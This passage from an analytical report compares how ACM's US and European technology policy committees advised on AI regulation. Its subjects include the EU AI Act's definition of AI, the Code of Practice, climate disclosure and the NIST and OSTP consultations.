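Here the x's are the facts and the b's are the weights, which a computer works out from past loans. A lender can combine many such models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their outputs, and can then combine several ensembles. The committee asked at what point this stops being a statistical method and becomes machine learning, and found no limit in the definition. It concluded that using a statistical technique should not by itself take a system outside the Act, since the risk comes from what the system does.

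If a lender feeds the outputs of several logistic regressions into another, the result has the structure of a small neural network, which everyone would call AI. A biased regression can lead a lender to refuse a creditworthy applicant just as a biased neural network can, though the bias is easier to find in the regression because it is simpler.

The committee's reasoning was less careful than its example. The Act contains no express exception for statistical methods, so the committee was disputing a reading of the recital, not a rule. It also wrote that the definition classifies systems by risk, but the definition does not mention risk. Risk determines which duties apply once a system counts as AI. The committee could have drawn a better argument from the survey itself. There, the Commission explained that inference includes deriving a model from data before use, which is how a lender obtains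 the weights in a logistic regression.

DOT Europe (2021), which represents internet companies, had also warned legislators about "vaguely defined categories" and asked them to focus the Act on harmful applications of AI. The committee wanted to limit the definition too, because it feared that the wording might cover conventional tools that restructure computer code or scan it for security flaws.

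The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 largely went against the committee. They exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods from the definition, giving linear and logistic regression as examples, on the grounds that such systems can infer but do only basic data processing. The guidelines set no complexity limit, so the question about ensembles remains open. A bank could cite them to argue that a single regression is excluded, but could make that argument much less confidently for an ensemble of ensembles. It therefore has a reason to describe its system as a single regression.

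The committee's most frequent request about the prohibitions was for real examples of what is and is not allowed. It also wanted a definition of "reasonably likely" harm. It warned that software which "supports" a police officer's assessment of a suspect must not in effect make the decision, and it thought such software should always report its chance of error.

Some of the committee's examples did not fit the prohibitions. It cited discriminatory hiring tools as exploiting vulnerable people, but that ban applies only to systems that distort someone's behaviour, which a hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants does not do. Under the ban on predicting crimes from a person's profile, it cited companies tracking people with facial recognition, but such tracking does not predict crimes. If anything, these mistakes support the committee's request for clearer guidance. The guidelines do give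 many examples, but the Commission had already announced that it was collecting them when the committee replied.

### ACM's claims about the Code

On 15 January 2025, the committee commented on the second draft of the Code in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025). It wrote that the drafters had integrated eight of its 12 earlier recommendations into the main text. It repeated the four they had left out: limiting the Code to providers (number 1), grading duties by risk, including likelihood and impact (2), dropping automated AI research (6), and replacing "deployment" with "release" where the Code meant making a model available (11). It also added recommendations for an incident register and a plan for dealing with security breaches.

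The committee was generous in counting eight of its 12 recommendations as integrated. It would be closer to say that the drafters moved towards its position on most points. The committee counted its two recommendations on other kinds of data and models as integrated, yet asked the drafters to state both explicitly in the main text. It found the involvement of subject experts in evaluations only "implicit". For its recommendation on measuring scientific rigour, it pointed to no change and repeated the request almost word for word. However, it acknowledged that the drafters had moved towards its first recommendation, which it counted as left out.

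After the final Code appeared, ACM made the broader claim that the Code now incorporated "several" of the committee's recommendations (*Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 24 July 2025). The announcement lists the subjects of the main recommendations, including scope, risk definitions, metadata and cooperation with AI safety organisations, but does not identify which ones the drafters accepted. It does not mention automated AI research, the subject on which the committee had pressed the Commission hardest.

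Even where the Code matches a recommendation, the drafters may have got the idea elsewhere. Many organisations comment on EU texts, and JD Supra, a legal news service, counted 304 responses to the Act's original proposal alone. Several organisations may ask for the same change, and each can then find its request in the result. The drafters revised the third version of the Code after feedback from stakeholders in general, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which does not credit ACM.

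ACM's request and the resulting code may also match because both drew on the Act. The Act already defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a code written to implement it would probably have included both even without ACM. The code would probably also have limited the safety duties to providers, because the Act had already assigned those duties to them.

Better evidence would be a distinctive phrase or idea that was missing from one draft but appeared in the committee's comments and then in the next draft, preferably one that no other respondent had proposed. An acknowledgement from the drafters would be stronger evidence still. The committee could have had some influence, because the second draft came out about three weeks after its first comments. That draft's greater emphasis on models beyond text and images is a plausible example. ACM has shown that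 the committee took part and that the drafters agreed with it on several points, but not that they would have written a different Code without it.

### Climate disclosure

Unlike the committee's earlier submissions, its 2025 policy brief on climate disclosure proposes changes to the Act itself. Philipp Hacker, Nicolas Alder, Kai Ebert and Ralf Herbrich wrote the brief. According to ACM's summary, they criticise the Act's disclosure rules for omitting the energy models consume in use, AI's indirect emissions and its water consumption.

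Omitting the energy used to run a model (inference) matters because a company trains each version once but may run it billions of times. A provider could report a modest figure for training and leave out most of the electricity. Indirect emissions come from what people do with AI. If an oil company uses a model to find and extract more oil, the data centre's electricity use will not account for the extra emissions.

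The same four people had set out much of the argument in *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024). They proposed interpreting the existing Act to cover inference, and they recommended measuring servers' total energy use as the most suitable method. They also wanted the figures to be public so that customers could compare providers and researchers could check the claims. Indirect emissions would be much harder to report than electricity, because a provider often does not know what its customers do with a model and would have to guess what they would have done without it.

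The Code partly meets the brief's requests. Its documentation form covers energy use in training and, where applicable, in inference, according to the Green Software Foundation, an industry group that promotes software with lower emissions. But a provider can be excused if it lacks critical information from the company that supplies its computers or hardware. Many providers rent their computing power, so this exception could be large. Providers also fill in the form for regulators and business customers, so it does not give the public the access the brief called for.

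## How the US and European positions compare

The European committee commented on the draft AI Act on 5 August 2021, and on 19 August the US committee sent advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, about a planned AI Risk Management Framework. The law firm Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) describes the framework as voluntary, risk-based guidance on designing, developing and deploying AI systems.

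### A letter to NIST

The European committee had worked through a legal text and asked for more precision in particular articles. The US committee's letter was much shorter and more general. In it, the committee agreed with NIST that ethical values depend on the norms and laws of particular societies. It recommended the 2017 joint statement, which was attached, and ACM's Code of Ethics, revised in 2018, and offered further help. It made no proposals about the framework's structure.

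Most of this difference comes from what each government had asked. The Commission had published numbered articles, so the European committee could object to Article 6. NIST had only requested information about a framework it had not yet written.

The US committee said more once it had a text to discuss. NIST issued a concept paper in December 2021 and invited the committee to find reviewers among its members. Several members, including Baeza-Yates and Chen, replied as individuals in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*. A publication list hosted by Clarkson University credits these comments to the US committee, but they never became one of its formal positions. NIST then took comments on a first full draft until 29 April 2022. Matthews, Shapiro and Baeza-Yates wrote the committee's reply, arguing that a system with a very large number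 of users needs more safeguards than one with a thousand.

Still, a committee can answer an open request in specific terms. The US committee did so in March 2022, when it responded to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for advice on updating the national plan for AI research.

### US advice since 2021

In *Comments in Response to RFI* (Matthews, 2022), the committee told OSTP that the plan should use the "broadest possible definition" of AI, including simpler automated decision-making, because the ethical and safety problems are similar however complex the algorithm is. The committee also said the plan should rank systems in tiers by their impact on people and society, with stricter testing, documentation and explanation required in higher tiers, regardless of the system's complexity or the company's size.

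The committee wanted the highest standards for systems that affect life and liberty, and for those used in hiring, housing, credit and the allocation of public resources. These standards included independent verification, audit trails and analysis of past failures.

In 2022 Clarkson University described Matthews as part of the NIST team developing the framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The US committee therefore probably had closer contact with the drafters than its letters alone suggest, though this does not show which ideas came from the committee.

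The committee was busy with AI over the following year. Medsker (2024), in *FY 2024 Annual Report*, listed 11 policy documents for the year to June 2024, seven of them about AI. Besides its comments to the Departments of State and Commerce on the G7 principles, the committee wrote to:

- OSTP about national AI priorities (7 July 2023)
- the Food and Drug Administration about AI in drug development (7 August)
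- the Federal Election Commission about deceptive campaign material (15 October)
- the Copyright Office about AI and copyright (29 November)
- the Office of Management and Budget about federal agencies' own use of AI (5 December)

It also issued a statement on 6 October about systems that detect AI-generated content.

The record is much thinner for 2025 and 2026, when federal policy changed direction. In February 2025, OSTP asked for ideas for a new AI Action Plan, with replies due by 15 March. Just Security names ten respondents, including OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, but not ACM. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) then advised against directing federal AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", though it said the federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent laws". It also recommended asking the public which federal rules hinder AI. OSTP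 (2025) asked in September, with replies due by 27 October.

No reply from the US committee to either request has been found. It is also unclear whether the committee responded when NIST asked about the security of AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments on that request in March 2026. The committee may still have responded to any of these requests, since summaries of consultations name only some of the respondents.

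If the committee did reply, its earlier advice would have been awkward, because OSTP was looking for requirements to remove. The committee had asked for independent verification and had joined the Europeans in calling for mandatory audit trails, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn either recommendation.

The committee's remit includes state governments, but there is no clear evidence that it commented on state AI bills in these years. Earlier, in 2022, someone filed the US version of ACM's 2017 statement as testimony to the Maryland legislature. The document does not identify who filed it, so the committee may not have been involved.

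### Four points of comparison

The table separates what each committee has said alone from what they have said together.

| Point | US committee alone | European committee alone | Joint statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Broadest definition of AI; tiers by impact | Statistical methods should count; tiers by likelihood and severity | Algorithms used in decisions about people; later also generative AI |
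| Responsibility | Standards attach to the system, with no division between developer and user | Separate duties for providers and deployers | Institutions answer for the algorithms they use |
| Binding rules | Highest standards for high-impact systems | Supports the AI Act's risk-based approach, with changes | Mandatory audit trails; mandatory independent verification for critical systems |
| Environmental cost | No separate position found | Fuller disclosure under the AI Act; binding targets for data centres | Systems should report their estimated impact |

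The US and European committees take similar positions on which systems the rules should cover. Suppose a small lender scores a thousand applicants with a logistic regression and a large bank scores millions with a neural network. The US committee would hold both to its highest standards because both decide who gets credit, and would ask for more safeguards at the bank because it affects more people. The European committee also thought that using a statistical technique should not by itself exempt a lender from the rules. Its risk tiers would account for the likelihood of harm, which the US committee's advice to OSTP does not mention.

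The European committee was more cautious about how far the definition should extend because it did not want the AI Act to cover ordinary coding tools. The US committee's "broadest possible definition" might cover those tools, but the committee justified that breadth by pointing to automated decisions about people's lives, which a tool that tidies up code does not make.

The European committee has been more specific about responsibility than the US committee, largely because the Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. It asked to keep deployers out of the Code of Practice but was willing to include them if they were properly represented, so its request was consistent with the joint principle that an institution answers for the algorithms it uses. The US committee's tiers leave open whether the developer or the user must do the testing, so a lender and its software supplier,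 for example, could each expect the other to do it. According to ACM, the European committee has also advised the Commission on product liability for AI.

The US and European committees' positions differ mainly because their governments asked for comments on different things. The EU asked about a law and a code for complying with it, whereas NIST and OSTP asked about a voluntary framework and a research plan. Neither of those could have made independent verification compulsory, however firmly the US committee recommended it. The committees' documents do not show that the Europeans favour regulation and the Americans prefer voluntary guidance. The US committee supported mandatory regulations on digital accessibility in May 2024, so it has no general objection to binding rules, and the European committee asked the Commission to drop automated AI research from the Code's list of systemic risks.

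The Council's 2023 TechBrief on generative AI also called for "swift but proportionate policy action" at local, national and international levels, as Medsker (2023) reported in *AI Policy Matters*. This comes close to a policy recommendation, which TechBriefs are not supposed to make, but it doesn't specify whether the action should be binding.

Environmental impact is the clearest example of an issue on which only one committee, the European one, has developed its own position. In 2025 it followed its climate disclosure work with a brief on data centres. It told the Commission that EU law lacked binding efficiency targets and comprehensive reporting duties for data centres. It asked for enforceable standards on energy and water, rules covering more facilities, and long-term planning for the growth in demand from AI. It had earlier criticised the proposed Chips Act, the EU's plan to expand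 semiconductor manufacturing, for ignoring the climate impact of making chips.

None of the US committee's 11 documents from the year to June 2024 has a title about the environment. But the committee helped write the 2022 principle on environmental impact, so the lack of such titles is not evidence that it disagrees with the Europeans.

### Contradictions and cross-border comments

The committees do not appear to have contradicted each other directly on AI, though they might come closest to it on general-purpose models. The US committee wanted the rigour of testing to depend on a system's impact, not its complexity, while the AI Act puts additional duties on the most capable models regardless of how customers use them. The European committee suggested changes to those duties but did not reject a separate category for these models. However, capability is not the same as complexity, and the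 US committee gave its advice before ChatGPT existed. It could reasonably argue today that a very capable model has a large impact because so many products depend on it.

Neither committee is known to have commented on the other region's law. The European committee's region includes Britain, and it advised the British government on its National Data Strategy, according to ACM's *Public Policy*. The committee's comments to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council concerned shared terminology rather than American legislation.

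In March 2022, the US committee recommended tiers of risk, with hiring and credit near the top. The European committee had commented seven months earlier on the AI Act, which had a similar structure, but the US committee mentioned neither the Act nor those comments.

### Work outside the joint channel

The European committee had already worked on algorithms without the US committee. On 8 March 2018, less than ten months after endorsing the American principles, it published a white paper with Informatics Europe, *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018). The paper had 11 authors, none of whom represented the US committee. Ten worked at European universities or research institutes, and the other, Oliver Grau, worked at Intel.

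The white paper on automated decision making covered a much larger subject than the two-page joint statement. It had separate sections on the technical, ethical, economic, societal, legal and educational effects of automated decisions, according to the University of Zurich's *White Paper on automated decision making published*. Its conclusion, reproduced by TU Wien Informatics, argued that these aspects are so interconnected that it is "inappropriate to focus on any one feature", and that the computing professions have an obligation to start a conversation with other disciplines. ACM presented the paper's ten recommendations as advice to both policymakers and industry.

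This gave the European committee its own position without replacing the joint one. Hankin, Grau and Bran Knowles worked on the white paper and later helped with the 2022 joint statement, so they may have brought some of the paper's ideas into it.

The US committee's work has also reached European officials without a joint text from the two committees. ACM reported that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers cited the US committee's algorithm principles in a cybersecurity report, along with a white paper on cybersecurity from the European committee.

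The second draft of the Code of Practice referred to the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. In January 2025, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee stressed the importance of alignment with these institutes in its ninth recommendation on the draft. It argued that they could support testing and define standard frameworks, and asked the Commission to name more such organisations and explain what it expected of them. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

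The committee also recommended cybersecurity resources from outside the EU, including a catalogue of attack methods from the American non-profit MITRE and machine learning principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It still wanted European standards bodies to write standards for the Act.

CAISI is part of NIST, the agency that the US committee had been advising since 2021. In these comments, the European committee advised the Commission on transatlantic cooperation but did not point it to the US committee's advice or propose that the two committees help connect the regulators.

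### Shared principles or separate advisers

One reading of this record is that the committees agree on principles and divide the work of applying them by region. ACM describes its own arrangement in much this way, with the Council coordinating. The US committee's letters fit this account, since it attached the 2017 statement in both August 2021 and March 2022 and told each agency that the European committee supported it. (In March 2022 it attached the January 2017 version, which has no European approval date.)

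The two committees may instead be separate advisers who occasionally write together. The European comments on the second draft of the Code fit this reading better. They contain 14 recommendations and a list of the committee's earlier submissions to the EU, but mention none of the three joint statements. The US committee's plan in 2024 to look for common concerns also suggests that the two had no standing shared agenda seven years after their first joint statement.

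The lack of contradictions supports the first reading less than it seems to. The joint principles are broad enough to fit many policies, and computing experts can agree without consulting each other. Both committees told their governments that AI rules should cover simple statistical scoring, but they did so nearly three years apart.

The second reading therefore describes the committees' work on pending legislation better, although the first is fair about their principles. The G7 consultation of October 2023 is the most useful test because both committees were commenting on the same international principles, so dividing work by region gave them little reason to comment separately. They still sent separate comments, four days apart, even though they had published joint principles on generative AI less than four months earlier. The European chair had a seat on the US committee, so they may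 have compared drafts first.
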